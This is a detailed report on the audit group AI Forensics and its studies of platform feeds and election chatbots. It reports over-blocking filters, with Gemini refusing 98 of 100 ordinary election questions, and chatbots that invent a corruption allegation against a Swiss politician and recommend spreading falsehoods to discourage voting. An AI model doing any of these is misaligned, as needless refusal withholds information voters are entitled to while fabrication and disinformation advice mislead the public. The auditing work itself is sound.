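# AI Forensics, formerly Tracking Exposed: auditing feeds, chatbots and advertising from outside

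## From Tracking Exposed to AI Forensics: people, money and strategy

AI Forensics is a European non-profit based in Paris. Its researchers test the systems that large technology companies use to control what people see online, including social media feeds, search engines, chatbots and advertising. They do this without the companies' help or permission and share the results with journalists, policymakers and regulators. The organisation grew out of Tracking Exposed, a project that the programmer and privacy activist Claudio Agosti started in 2016.

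### Auditing from outside

Much of the work concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees and in what order, as in a TikTok feed or YouTube's column of suggested videos. Because these systems can draw on each user's past activity, two people who open the same app at the same moment may see quite different things. A researcher can therefore learn little about the system as a whole from one person's screen.

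In an adversarial audit, researchers test a company's system from outside, without the company's permission or help. They get their data in three ways. In scraping, software automatically copies what a website or app displays. Sock puppets are accounts or browsers that researchers run to imitate users, so that they can change one thing, such as the country, and keep the rest constant. In data donation, real users let researchers collect what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension.

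All of this is laborious. Agosti (2023) recalled in *Tracking Exposed Evolution* that the early studies were limited by how many people the team could persuade to install the extension, or how many puppet accounts it could manage "without losing our minds". The Mozilla Foundation's profile of the organisation, *AI Forensics*, notes that platforms can also detect the puppets and block them.

AI Forensics sometimes collects data through companies' official APIs (application programming interfaces). According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), however, these APIs leave out the data that would show how recommendations come about, and researchers can be less sure that the data they do provide is intact than when they copy it from the screen. Agosti's group had already found that only a small share of the recommendations in YouTube's API matched those on the page.

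The organisation's own infrastructure runs puppet accounts automatically. A researcher sets the experimental conditions, the schedule and the computer's apparent location, and the software records how the platform responds. Until 2023 the software relied on web versions of the platforms. The team then added support for mobile devices, because most of the services it studies are designed mainly for phones and often behave differently in a browser.

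### The law behind the work

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets duties for online platforms and search engines. The strictest duties apply to services that have more than 45 million EU users and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Amazon had 181 million EU users in 2023, about four times that threshold. Very large services must assess the systemic risks they create and then reduce them. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) traces these duties to Articles 34 and 35 of the law.

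A systemic risk is a risk of harm to society rather than to one customer. In a 2026 interview with Ströbele Romero, *We can have retaliation against us*, AI Forensics director Marc Faddoul gave as examples damage to elections, damage to mental health and harm to women through online abuse. He considers the DSA by far the most important law for his organisation, partly because its concept of systemic risk is so broad.

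In 2023 AI Forensics and the company CheckFirst examined search results in Amazon's Belgian and French bookstores, along with a network of recommendations covering some 60,000 books. They found problematic search results, recommendations that confined readers to "book bubbles", and sexually explicit titles among the suggestions. AI Forensics called these systemic risks and presented the work to Commission officials and to ARCOM, the French media regulator. It is up to the regulator, however, to decide whether a company has failed in its duties under the DSA.

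### Three dates, three founders

Agosti began Tracking Exposed in 2016 with help from Italian "hacktivists", programmers who put their skills to political use. Agosti, Faddoul and Salvatore Romano founded AI Forensics in 2021, according to AI Forensics' *About Us*. UIA's yearbook entry, *Artificial Intelligence Forensics (AI Forensics)*, gives the same year. The older name stayed in use after that. The Tracking Exposed collective ended at the beginning of 2023, and the move to the new name was complete that May.

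Agosti divided the project's history into a hacktivist experiment (2016–2018), an academic tool (2018–2021) and finally "the NGO path". The founders most likely set up the non-profit in 2021 and kept publishing under the familiar name Tracking Exposed until the rebranding.

EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* describes Agosti as a self-taught hacker and developer. He became a privacy activist in 2000, when his main worry was government surveillance, and turned to companies as their influence grew. He now advises AI Forensics on strategy. Faddoul designed algorithms, then studied YouTube's recommender system at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining Tracking Exposed. He is the organisation's director and public face. According to IMS Luxembourg's speaker biography, *Marc Faddoul*, he has advised ARCOM and expert committees of the European Commission, and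 has testified before the French Senate and the European Parliament. Romano joined Tracking Exposed as head of research and still holds that post. Tech Policy Press' *Salvatore Romano* notes that he is also a doctoral candidate at IN3, an internet research institute in Barcelona.

AI Forensics lists fourteen people. Six do research, three look after software and infrastructure, and five cover direction, operations, policy, fundraising and strategy. Its staff nearly doubled in 2023. Besides the three founders, at least three of the fourteen were among the contributors Agosti thanked when he closed Tracking Exposed, so the new organisation kept much of the old one's experience.

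### The Amsterdam years

A university grant turned the volunteer project into one with paid staff. Agosti had become a research associate at the University of Amsterdam under Stefania Milan, who led DATACTIVE, a project supported by the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research. Agosti, Milan and Davide Beraldo, a postdoctoral researcher, worked out a method to make studies of algorithms easier to replicate. In 2018 they won a further ERC grant to build on it, and called the new project Algorithms Exposed, or ALEX. Agosti described the grant as "substantial", and it let him plan eighteen months ahead for the first time.

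ALEX aimed to turn the group's scraping and data-donation software into a product that other researchers could use, to train those researchers, and to publish. Agosti's tools already covered Facebook, and versions for YouTube, Amazon and Pornhub followed. In February 2020 the group hired the design organisation Simply Secure to run a workshop on what good data donation looks like. A few months later Simply Secure advised the American newsroom The Markup on Citizen Browser, a similar tool. Agosti took this as evidence that his group's methods had spread, which is plausible, but sharing a consultant is only weak evidence of that.

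Most of the training took place at the winter and summer schools of the Digital Methods Initiative, a programme for social scientists who study platforms. At one of them, thirty students tried five ways of mapping personalisation and discrimination on Amazon, including possible price differences based on a shopper's spending power. Agosti said about 250 researchers had been trained since 2019, and he knew of at least 20 articles and 11 academic papers by them. These are his own counts, and he published no list to check them against.

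The schools also sharpened the distinction between studying people and studying platforms, which still shapes the organisation's work. Researchers who rely on data from the companies tend to study what people post and how others react to it. Agosti objected that this is a way to study people. To study the platform, a researcher needs to know what the software showed a user and what it left out, and that information exists on the user's screen.

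### Five strategies and a verdict

Agosti's closing account is also a theory of change, an explanation of how research is meant to alter what companies do. The group first built free tools because it expected people to make better choices, and lawmakers to make better laws, once they could see how profiling worked. The tools worked as he had hoped and produced findings wherever he used them, but he came to think that findings alone would not change Facebook's business model or its power. The research community was the second attempt, made in the hope that many more investigators would succeed where a few had not.

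By 2019 the group had more evidence than it could publish, and publication was not changing the platforms' behaviour. It turned to the courts, with money from the Digital Freedom Fund. One action was a privacy complaint against Pornhub, and another concerned a gig-economy company that Agosti did not name. After two years he judged the results inconclusive. The team could easily find a violation, but by the time it had documented one to a legal standard, the platform had changed and there was a new violation to document. The fourth attempt was alternative software, YouChoose.ai, which let video creators choose the recommendations beside their own YouTube videos. It worked as a proof of concept, but the group realised it was not good at marketing a product.

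The group turned to press exposure last. In 2022 it hired a communications consultant and published three reports on TikTok in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Major newspapers covered them, and six US senators wrote to TikTok's chief executive. According to Agosti, TikTok had to change or clarify its policy each time. He concluded that lawsuits were too slow, that the international press was "the most effective way to drive impact", and that the group had been pursuing too many things at once.

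That is the founder's verdict on his own project, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The senators did send their letter. It is much harder to establish that the reports paved the way for the 2023 congressional hearings on TikTok, since Washington had other reasons to question a Chinese-owned company. The Mozilla Foundation repeated the claim, but it had funded Tracking Exposed and so was not an independent source. The comparison with litigation is also uneven. The Pornhub action was still running when Agosti wrote, and he said elsewhere in the same account that it was too early to judge what the cases would achieve, so he was comparing only speed. The press campaign also had a single target, took place in wartime, and dealt with a subject that editors already wanted to cover.

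Still, the verdict settled that AI Forensics would keep the audits and give up its other projects. A separate campaign, StopDataPorn, took over the Pornhub action. The Hermes Center, an Italian digital-rights group, took over Makhno, a tool for recording content that platforms remove. Agosti moved the research with delivery riders and trade unions into an informal spin-off, the Reverse Engineering Task Force.

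AI Forensics has since returned to using the law, but indirectly. It does not sue, but it supplies evidence to regulators who can impose fines. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that his team aims its findings at regulators "especially to enforce existing regulation". This spares a small organisation the cost of a court case, but leaves it without control over the timetable.

### Funders, partners and independence

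For its first two years, Tracking Exposed relied on small sums: grants from the World Wide Web Foundation and the Shuttleworth Foundation, money from the cosmetics company Lush through the KeepItOn campaign against internet shutdowns, and a prize from the Data Transparency Lab. These covered Agosti's bills and an occasional outside expert. After the ERC grant, it received support from Mozilla, the funder Reset and two EU innovation programmes.

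In 2023, the organisation's first year under its new name, its largest funder suddenly changed its funding model, which put what Faddoul called "a critical strain" on the finances. AI Forensics did not name the funder. The Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation stepped in quickly enough for the work to continue without a break, and the annual budget still rose 50% from the year before. Philanthropic funding and grants made up 82% of it, and contracts for joint work the other 18%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $178,000 in general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also invests in AI companies, in its round for the second half of 2023.

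AI Forensics names several funders as partners on its website, including Civitates, the European AI & Society Fund, Limelight, Luminate, Mozilla and Open Society. UIA also lists the Omidyar Network. These funders are less varied than they appear, because Luminate and the Omidyar Network both trace back to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, while Civitates and the European AI & Society Fund are pooled funds financed by several foundations.

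AI Forensics studied Microsoft's chatbot with AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, and took part in a joint study of TikTok and young people's mental health led by Amnesty International. It also works with the digital-rights network EDRi and belongs to the campaign coalition People vs Big Tech and to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. It has been a signatory of the EU's code on disinformation since 2023 and, according to its *Report September 2025* (2025), sits in the code's working groups on generative AI and on elections.

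AI Forensics is largely independent of the platforms, since its data does not come from them and none of the funders named here runs a service it audits. It is less independent of foundations. Funders can influence its work without altering any results, because they decide which subjects get money, and an organisation with four-fifths of its budget in grants will be aware of that. The events of 2023 also showed that one foundation's change of plan can threaten the whole operation. AI Forensics responded by looking for more multi-year money, more core funding (money not tied to a particular project) and more contracts. The first two should reduce funders' influence. Contracts bring in a client, and when the client is a regulator, it may both pay for the evidence and use it against a company. Faddoul said that regulators pay for some of the studies they request and not for others.

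He would like more public money, but in a different form. Much of the EU money on offer comes through its Horizon research programme, typically as three-year projects for consortia of ten or more organisations. He objected that nobody can know three years ahead what will need auditing, and pointed out that age verification was not a priority two years earlier.

Elon Musk has criticised the purpose of the work more than its funding. When the Commission fined his platform X, in a case to which AI Forensics had contributed evidence, Musk attacked the fine as censorship of American free speech. Faddoul called that "complete nonsense" in his interview with Ströbele Romero and did not argue the point further. He was also worried about his organisation's safety. He said the US Department of Justice had obtained the case file from X and leaked it without redacting the names of people at AI Forensics,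 which exposes them to harassment and possibly to legal action. He said the Commission currently offers them no protection and the risk is "all on us". He wants a legal safe harbour for public-interest research.

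## Auditing recommendation feeds on Facebook, YouTube, Pornhub and TikTok

To audit a feed, researchers compare what a platform shows to two or more users and try to work out what caused the difference. Tracking Exposed did this with volunteers and sock puppets, often using the same browser extension for both.

### Collecting and comparing feeds

Volunteers start donating data when they install the extension. For a study of YouTube in March 2020, Tracking Exposed asked volunteers to open the YouTube homepage, scroll down and close it. They then opened five BBC videos about Covid-19, each in a different language, waited ten seconds on each, and returned to the homepage. Everyone followed the same sequence within the same two days. The volunteers differed in viewing history, location and language, and could choose whether to log in.

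The extension copied the code of each page and sent it to a server. *YTTREX* (Sanna, Romano and colleagues, 2020) explains that software on the server extracted the title, publisher, age, length and view count of every recommended video, along with the browser's language and whether the volunteer was logged in. The team identified each browser by a pseudonym and collected no email addresses or Google profiles. Volunteers received 20 recommendations, or at least 80 if they scrolled down, so the team compared only the top 20.

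In a sock-puppet audit the researchers control the viewing history as well. Tracking Exposed's *FilterTube* describes a simple version in which people did the browsing manually. Starting with clean browsers, one group watched six videos from progressive channels and the other watched six from conservative channels. Everyone then searched YouTube for "American Elections", "Coronavirus" and, as a control, "New Year", while the extension recorded the results. If the two groups consistently got different results, their viewing history was the likely cause.

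An invented example shows how to measure such a difference. Account A has watched cooking videos and account B has watched football. Both open the same news clip, and each receives ten recommendations. Four titles are on both lists, so there are 16 different titles in all and the overlap (the Jaccard index) is 4/16, or 25%. YouTube might also give different lists to two identical accounts by chance, so the researcher adds account C, which has watched the same cooking videos as A. If A and C have seven titles in common, their overlap is 7/13, or 54%. The gap between 54% and 25% is evidence of personalisation, and it becomes convincing once it holds for many accounts over several days.

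### Facebook and the Italian election of 2018

The group's early audits concentrated on Facebook and politics. *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018) describes the most detailed one, an experiment around the Italian parliamentary election of 4 March 2018. The researchers asked Italian voters to choose thirty public Facebook pages, six for each of five political orientations: left, centre-left, right, far right and the Five Star Movement, a populist party. They then created six accounts that had no friends and followed all thirty pages. Five of the accounts also each "liked" the six pages of a different orientation, and the sixth, the undecided one, liked nothing.

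From 10 January to 6 March, the extension scrolled through each feed once an hour between 7 am and 7 pm and saved a snapshot of the posts it found. A complete run would have produced 728 snapshots per account. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, a longer paper by the same team (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018), reports actual totals of 504 to 674, because computers lost power and pop-ups sometimes had to be answered by hand. The team used averages per snapshot to account for the gaps.

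The researchers also downloaded every post the thirty pages had published to work out what an unfiltered feed would have looked like. They used Facebook's official API for this, despite the group's distrust of APIs. If Facebook put the newest post first, a page that wrote 10% of the posts would hold the top position 10% of the time. The team defined bias as a page's share of the feed minus this expected share. If that page held the top position 30% of the time, its bias would be plus 20 percentage points.

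Likes affected what each account saw, especially at the top of the feed. In the centre-left account, pages it had liked held the top position more than 70% of the time. In the far-right account's feed, however, centre-left posts were the most common. Far-right posts made up only about a quarter of that feed, though this was still a larger share than in any other account. The undecided account's feed was also skewed, in much the same way as the right-wing account's, and Five Star posts appeared in it more often than expected from their number.

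The experiment's weak point is that it used only one account for each political orientation. The team calculated confidence intervals by resampling the posts it had collected, but this can't show which posts a second account with the same likes would have seen. Hargreaves and colleagues planned to add accounts with similar profiles later. They also warned that the way they sorted pages into political camps was open to question and that their interest was in the method. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook filtered these six feeds heavily, and for reasons other than likes, but poor evidence about which parties Facebook favoured across Italy.

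### La Repubblica and the secret list

*La Repubblica*, a centre-left newspaper, was prominent in the feeds whatever the account's politics. Agosti (2023), in *Everything I've learned about holding algorithmic power to account*, inferred that Facebook had a secret list of credible news sources. He wrote that *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book on Facebook by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, later confirmed this.

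The passage he quotes is about a different event. The day after the 2020 US election, Facebook staff asked Mark Zuckerberg to give more weight in the News Feed to "news ecosystem quality" scores, a secret internal ranking of publishers, and he agreed. The passage shows that Facebook scored publishers, but this was an emergency measure taken more than two years after the Italian vote. The passage doesn't mention Italy or *La Repubblica*, or indicate that the scores existed in 2018.

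The Italian data fit several explanations. Hargreaves and colleagues suggested that Facebook might filter news less than posts by parties and candidates, but they gave *Il Giornale* as a counter-example. This right-wing newspaper published more than any other page in the sample but hardly appeared except in the right-wing account. Facebook might have given *La Repubblica* a higher credibility score, *La Repubblica*'s posts might have attracted more clicks and comments, or Facebook might have penalised pages that post too often. The extension recorded each post's likes and shares, so researchers could partly test these explanations by comparing equally popular posts from the two newspapers. Until someone does that, Agosti's list is only a reasonable suspicion.

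### YouTube: conspiracy videos and Covid-19

Faddoul had audited YouTube before he joined Tracking Exposed. In January 2019 YouTube promised to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, and Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid checked whether it had. Their paper was *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (2020). Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software collected the first 20 recommendations from the latest video on each of about 1,100 news and information channels. They analysed more than 8 million recommendations. The software used American internet addresses and no cookies, so YouTube had no viewing history to draw on.

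To sort the videos, the team trained a classifier on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. It relied mainly on viewers' comments, but also used titles, descriptions and transcripts. The team tested it on 340 videos they had labelled by hand. Of the videos it flagged, 78% were about conspiracies, and it found 86% of the conspiracy videos in the test.

Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and about 3% at their lowest, around the start of June 2019. YouTube said that people were spending 50% less time on such recommendations by June and 70% less by December. Faddoul and colleagues found this mostly consistent with their own data, although they counted recommendations and YouTube measured viewing time. The improvement looked smaller when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos. By that measure, the share had been rising again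 since May 2019 and ended only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

YouTube had also been selective. Ten channels that once supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations fell below 0.5%, while five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. The researchers inferred that YouTube could detect conspiracy videos well enough and was choosing which to demote. The company had earlier rejected the wider charge that its software favours extreme content. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, denied that such content is more engaging, and YouTube said that viewing time was only one of several factors in its recommendations. The study can't settle that argument because it measured only what YouTube recommended.

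It also left out personalisation, which the Covid-19 audit studied. In that audit, 68 volunteers all started from the same BBC videos, yet 57% of the videos YouTube recommended appeared only once in the dataset, and only about 17% appeared more than five times. Sanna and colleagues concluded that "the filter bubble is real", meaning that the software encloses each user in a separate world of information.

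That is a stronger claim than the data support. The audit had no matching accounts, so some of the variety may have come from normal changes in YouTube's lists over the two days. Volunteers with English-language browsers received some videos that nobody else did, but a difference in language is not really a bubble in the usual sense. The audit began with a more specific suspicion, that YouTube removed Covid-19 conspiracy theories less thoroughly in languages other than English. The team could neither confirm nor reject that hypothesis.

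The comparison with YouTube's official API was more productive. On the day of the test, the researchers asked the API for videos related to each of the five BBC clips, and it returned 50 titles per clip. These included only 11% of the videos that YouTube had recommended to logged-in volunteers. The figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a list of 50 could never cover everything that dozens of people saw, but the list's length doesn't explain why some of the most frequently recommended videos were missing too. No volunteer's recommendations matched the API's. Many academic papers on YouTube had relied on this API, which according to Sanna and colleagues offers "just a generic representation of an ideal user". Tracking Exposed's *Initial analysis* adds a practical reason for avoiding APIs: a platform can block or limit them.

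YouChoose.ai, the group's prototype for replacing YouTube's recommendations, showed recommendations chosen by creators on the YouTube page itself, without the company's permission. It never reached a wide audience, but Agosti reported in 2023 that a group from Berkeley and MIT was using it with several hundred participants to study how personalised recommendations affect what people watch. Such an experiment can measure this effect because the researchers change the recommendations and then observe what participants do.

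### Pornhub: a study and a complaint

The Pornhub work began in 2019 with Giulia Corona, a student at the Politecnico di Milano who wanted to write her thesis about the site's algorithm. A version of the extension was ready a month later. The group advertised on Reddit, and about a hundred volunteers carried out a fixed sequence of actions on the site. Agosti thought their data was enough to start understanding how the recommendations worked.

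Rama, Bainotti and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on automated visits for *The platformization of gender and sexual identities*, the project's academic paper in *Porn Studies*. They loaded Pornhub's homepage 1,600 times from Italy without logging in. They also collected 25,000 videos that Pornhub suggested to ten automated accounts with different declared genders.

The repeated visits gave the researchers a baseline, which the Covid-19 audit had lacked. The first 600 visits recorded 27,508 video placements but only 122 different videos, so the homepage varied little for visitors without an account. The researchers then tried different accounts, internet addresses, operating systems and browsers to see what changed it. The visitor's location determined sections such as "Most Viewed Videos in Italy". The user's gender, if declared, seemed to matter most.

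Pornhub asks new users to complete the phrases "I am" and "I like" from fixed lists, and the options for "I am" include "Couple". Rama and colleagues argue that these categories and the recommendations built on them reinforce a heterosexual, male view of sexuality. Their data support the claim that Pornhub treats users differently by gender. The site could plausibly also affect how people understand their own sexuality, but establishing that would require evidence from users.

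The campaign StopDataPorn also used Tracking Exposed's research as the basis for a complaint against Pornhub under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It filed the complaint with the Italian data protection authority in 2022 and publicised it on 29 June 2023, as Clark (2023) reported in *Pornhub is subject of Italian GDPR complaint over consent, data-sharing, profiling*. It filed another in Cyprus, where the company that runs Pornhub has its legal seat. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pornhub faces complaint over alleged unlawful data collection*, the campaign accuses Pornhub of passing user data to undisclosed third parties and objects that the recommender system "unilaterally assigns sexual preferences to each individual without their knowledge". MindGeek, then Pornhub's parent company, declined to comment.

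The *Porn Studies* paper supports only part of this, because the gender that mattered most in its tests was the one users had declared. In response to the complaint, the Italian authority, the Garante privacy, asked the operator whether it profiles users, how and for what purpose. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced data protection investigation into Pornhub (MG Freesites Ltd)* lists the case as under deliberation since 11 July 2023.

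### TikTok in Russia and Poland

Agosti's group chose TikTok for its 2022 reports on Russia because it was one of the last platforms still operating there. Agosti credited the reports with changing the company's policy but didn't say whether TikTok altered its software, its rules or only its explanations.

AI Forensics continued to audit TikTok under its new name. Its 2023 study with Amnesty International examined how the app's main feed, the For You page, could expose young people in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States to content that glorifies self-harm. AI Forensics also released the TikTok Global Observatory, a tool for comparing what the app recommends to logged-out visitors in almost 200 countries and territories.

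*Tiktok's Polish Elections Labels* (2025), AI Forensics' study of that year's Polish presidential election, focused more on labels than recommendations. It tested whether TikTok attached a label with election information to relevant videos, as it is supposed to. On 26 May the researchers searched for election hashtags from an account with no personalisation, using a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear to be in Poland. By following leads from one account to the next, they identified seven key accounts that alleged election fraud. These had published more than 1,200 posts since January. The researchers picked out 23 videos from April to June that claimed the election was rigged, with more than 4.5 million views in total.

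Nearly 80% of the 23 videos had no election label. Four contained AI-generated images without the required disclosure. The researchers also checked for labels while browsing from the United States, Germany, Brazil, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, which have large Polish communities, and found that TikTok showed them only to users in Poland. AI Forensics called this discrimination against a diaspora of more than 20 million, though that number presumably includes many descendants of emigrants who cannot vote in Poland.

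Eighty per cent here means about 18 of 23 videos, and the researchers had looked for accounts that spread fraud claims, so the figure doesn't describe Polish political content in general. The finding about location is firmer because it depends on a setting that TikTok controls and that anyone with a VPN could have checked at the time.

### Test accounts and real users

Global Witness, a campaign group, also ran a test with sock puppets during the same election. It found that TikTok showed its test accounts five times more content supporting the nationalist candidate, Karol Nawrocki, than his centrist rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. According to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025), TikTok called the method flawed, which is the usual objection to sock puppets.

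The company has a point. A new account has no friends or history, and it doesn't argue in the comments or skip a video after two seconds. Since TikTok's software responds to such behaviour, a test account's feed may differ considerably from a typical voter's. A tilt to the right could also come from how people react to the content. Brussels Signal mentions the argument that right-wing content attracts more likes, shares and comments because it is often provocative. Software that rewards engagement would then promote it without any political intent, although the effect on the feed would be the same.

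Real users' feeds avoid the problem of artificial behaviour, but Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse (2025) point out in *Democracy in the feed* that researchers need many such feeds to make comparisons. The Covid-19 audit had only 68 volunteers. They had answered a call on Tracking Exposed's own website, so they were probably more interested in algorithms than most YouTube users.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A missing election label is a fault no matter who finds it, and a video missing from the API is missing for every researcher. Faddoul's figures are more exposed to the problem. His team took the same measurements every day for over a year, which makes the decline in conspiracy recommendations credible for viewers without a watch history, but they couldn't say whether personalised recommendations declined at the same pace. Claims about what the average user sees, such as a general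 filter bubble on YouTube or a fivefold advantage for one candidate, are the hardest to defend with these methods.

TikTok didn't dispute researchers' findings about the search terms it suggested around German elections, according to the trade publication Net Influencer. The company had already excluded some accounts linked to the far-right party AfD from its search recommendations.

Even a complete record of someone's feed would not show how the feed affected them. People ignore much of what they scroll past, and they may watch a video because they already agree with it. Faddoul and colleagues conceded that the influence of filter bubbles on political opinion might have been overstated, but they suspected that conspiracy theories were a special case because other media rarely challenge them. To test this, researchers would have to track viewers as well as the videos recommended to them.

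## Auditing chatbots and image generators: Bing Chat, election campaigns and Grok

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers have no feed to compare, so they ask many questions, repeat some of them and judge the answers by written rules. AI Forensics began with elections, where many of the facts voters need, such as dates and candidates' names, are easy to check.

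### Bing Chat and three elections in 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot later that year. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with Bing's search engine, so it could use and cite current web pages. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) covers the chatbot's answers about the Bavarian and Hessian state elections of 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later.

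The two organisations held a workshop with academics and journalists to work out what voters might ask, then wrote 3,515 prompts in several languages. Automated browsers submitted the prompts to Bing Chat from German and Swiss internet addresses, with no user history and on the default settings. The browsers kept running into CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors, so the team could sample only 867 of the prompts. It ran these repeatedly and collected 5,759 conversations, each with one question and one answer. Thirteen coders then classified 1,374 of the conversations.

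The coders put each answer in one of three categories. An answer with any false statement was a factual error, whether the statement was plausible enough to mislead a voter or plain nonsense. An answer without errors was an evasion if the chatbot refused, answered a different question, objected to the question or warned that its information might be incomplete. The rest counted as accurate. This standard is strict, since a correct answer with a disclaimer counted as an evasion.

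| Language | Coded answers | Accurate | Evasion | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

In all, the coders found 420 answers with errors, 538 evasions and 416 accurate answers. The "one third" in *Prompting Elections*, AI Forensics' summary page for the project, is therefore 420 out of 1,374, or 31%. Half of the 836 answers that weren't evasions contained an error.

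Bing Chat did best in English, which is not an official language in any of the three places. Language may not explain all of the gap, because the team used French only in Switzerland, where the chatbot had trouble matching candidates to their parties and cantons, and the lost prompts may have left each language with a different mix of questions.

Many errors were outdated facts. Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the conservatives' lead candidate in Hesse, more than a year after he had retired from politics. The researchers asked 13 times in German who was running there. They got outdated names on 21 August, the right ones three days later and wrong ones again the following week.

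Bing Chat made up other answers. It falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobbying group, financed by pharmaceutical companies, to promote the legalisation of cannabis products. It invented such stories mainly when asked about controversies. One prompt asked it to explain why there were corruption allegations against a named politician. A voter who has heard a rumour might well ask that, but it is a harder test than asking for the election date.

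When the team shared its first results, Microsoft recommended using the "Precise" setting for sensitive topics. The researchers had used "Balanced", which was still the default when they wrote their report and which most voters had probably never changed. Microsoft also said it had corrected some of the answers. The team then repeated the six prompts it had sent to Microsoft and tried 14 that the company had not seen. Bing Chat now gave the right polling figures for Bavaria and refused to answer the question that had led it to recommend extremist Telegram channels. But it still gave wrong lists of Swiss candidates, and it made up a scandal in two of three attempts. AI Forensics' verdict that "little had changed" is a bit harsh given how small the retest was, although Microsoft does seem to have fixed particular answers more than the underlying system.

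The 31% figure applies only to this set of answers, not to everything a voter might have asked. The team lost three-quarters of its planned prompts, and nobody knows whether those would have produced more errors or fewer. Nine often-repeated questions supplied 372 of the coded answers, or 27%, so a few hard questions strongly affect the figure. Usually one coder judged each answer and a second joined in when the first was unsure, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have agreed. The model is also long out of date. The findings about false accusations and changing answers are more reliable, because these are faults however often they occur.

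### Filters before the European elections

A chatbot can also help a campaign mislead voters. In spring 2024 AI Forensics and *Nieuwsuur*, a Dutch public television programme, asked Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for campaign advice ahead of June's European Parliament elections. Some requests were ordinary, such as how to reach young voters, but one was for a plan to discourage people from voting. The chatbots repeatedly recommended spreading false information. After *Nieuwsuur* took the results to the companies, Microsoft and Google restricted their chatbots. OpenAI did not comment.

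The European Commission had also written to eight large services, including Bing and Google Search, on 14 March about the risks of generative AI to elections. On 17 May it sent Microsoft a second request, for internal documents and data on Copilot and Bing's image generator missing from the first reply. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies' answers are not public and that the Commission has not announced a formal investigation. Google was blocking the test prompts by late April, and Microsoft added its own filter in May. Because the broadcaster and the Commission were pressing the companies at the same time, it is impossible to say which of them prompted the changes.

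Both companies used a moderation layer, a filter around the chatbot that leaves the underlying model unchanged. The filter uses the user's question and the chatbot's draft answer to estimate how risky the conversation is. If the risk is above a certain level, the user sees a stock refusal instead of the answer.

In *Chatbots*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues measured how often this happened. They wrote 100 questions that citizens might ask, half about the EU elections and half about that year's US elections, and produced versions in ten languages. In July 2024 they used software to put each of the 1,000 prompts to Copilot twice. They tested Gemini and ChatGPT by hand, with 100 prompts in five languages.

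Gemini blocked 98 of its 100 prompts. Copilot blocked about half, and ChatGPT's web version had no election filter. On the EU elections, Copilot blocked 90% of prompts in English, 72% in French and 28% in German, the most widely spoken native language in the EU. Wording also mattered. In one test, "European parliamentary elections" set off the filter 81% of the time and "Euro elections" 62%.

Romano and colleagues made a mistake when they compared Gemini's 98% with 50% for Copilot "on the same English prompts". The 50% is Copilot's average across ten languages, and its rate in English was at least 90%. Their larger point about uneven protection holds, and it also applies to Google, whose filter covered the Gemini website but not the API, so other companies' products built on Gemini lacked it.

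A block rate doesn't measure accuracy. When asked whether voting in European elections is compulsory, ChatGPT answered that no member state requires it, but five do. Gemini blocked the same question, so its users got no answer, right or wrong. In 2023 AI Forensics criticised Bing Chat for dodging simple questions, and in 2024 it called for chatbots to block election questions consistently in every language. The two positions are compatible as long as chatbots are too unreliable to be trusted with election questions, but the case for blocking weakens as their answers improve.

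Block rates also go out of date quickly. About three months after the first tests, Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot again with 50 questions on the EU elections in four languages. It now blocked about 30% of them, and the rate in English had dropped from 90% to 30%. They found the change by chance. The elections were over by then, which may be why Microsoft relaxed the filter.

In German, the trend went the other way. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* covers three German state elections in September 2024. Copilot blocked about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported the problem to Microsoft, though the rate was still only 2% for some questions about parties or candidates. A manual check found clear inaccuracies in roughly 5–10% of the answers Copilot did give. That is far below the 2023 error rate, but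 the questions and coding were different, so the figures don't show how much Copilot had improved.

AlgorithmWatch could test the other models only through APIs. Gemini's API answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third, but the filter on the Gemini website would have blocked most of these answers. Microsoft gave AlgorithmWatch some usage data, which showed a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections in the four days around each one. Auditors seldom get such data, and without it they can test a chatbot's answers but can't tell how many voters ask it about elections.

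### Chatbot accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report widely different error rates. In tests by the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* project, the rate of verifiable errors fell from 8.2% to 0% for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to 0% for Google's AI between late 2025 and early 2026. The center also found that ChatGPT's candidate lists were incomplete for nearly 90% of queries about governors' races. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by the company Forum AI, which found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers.

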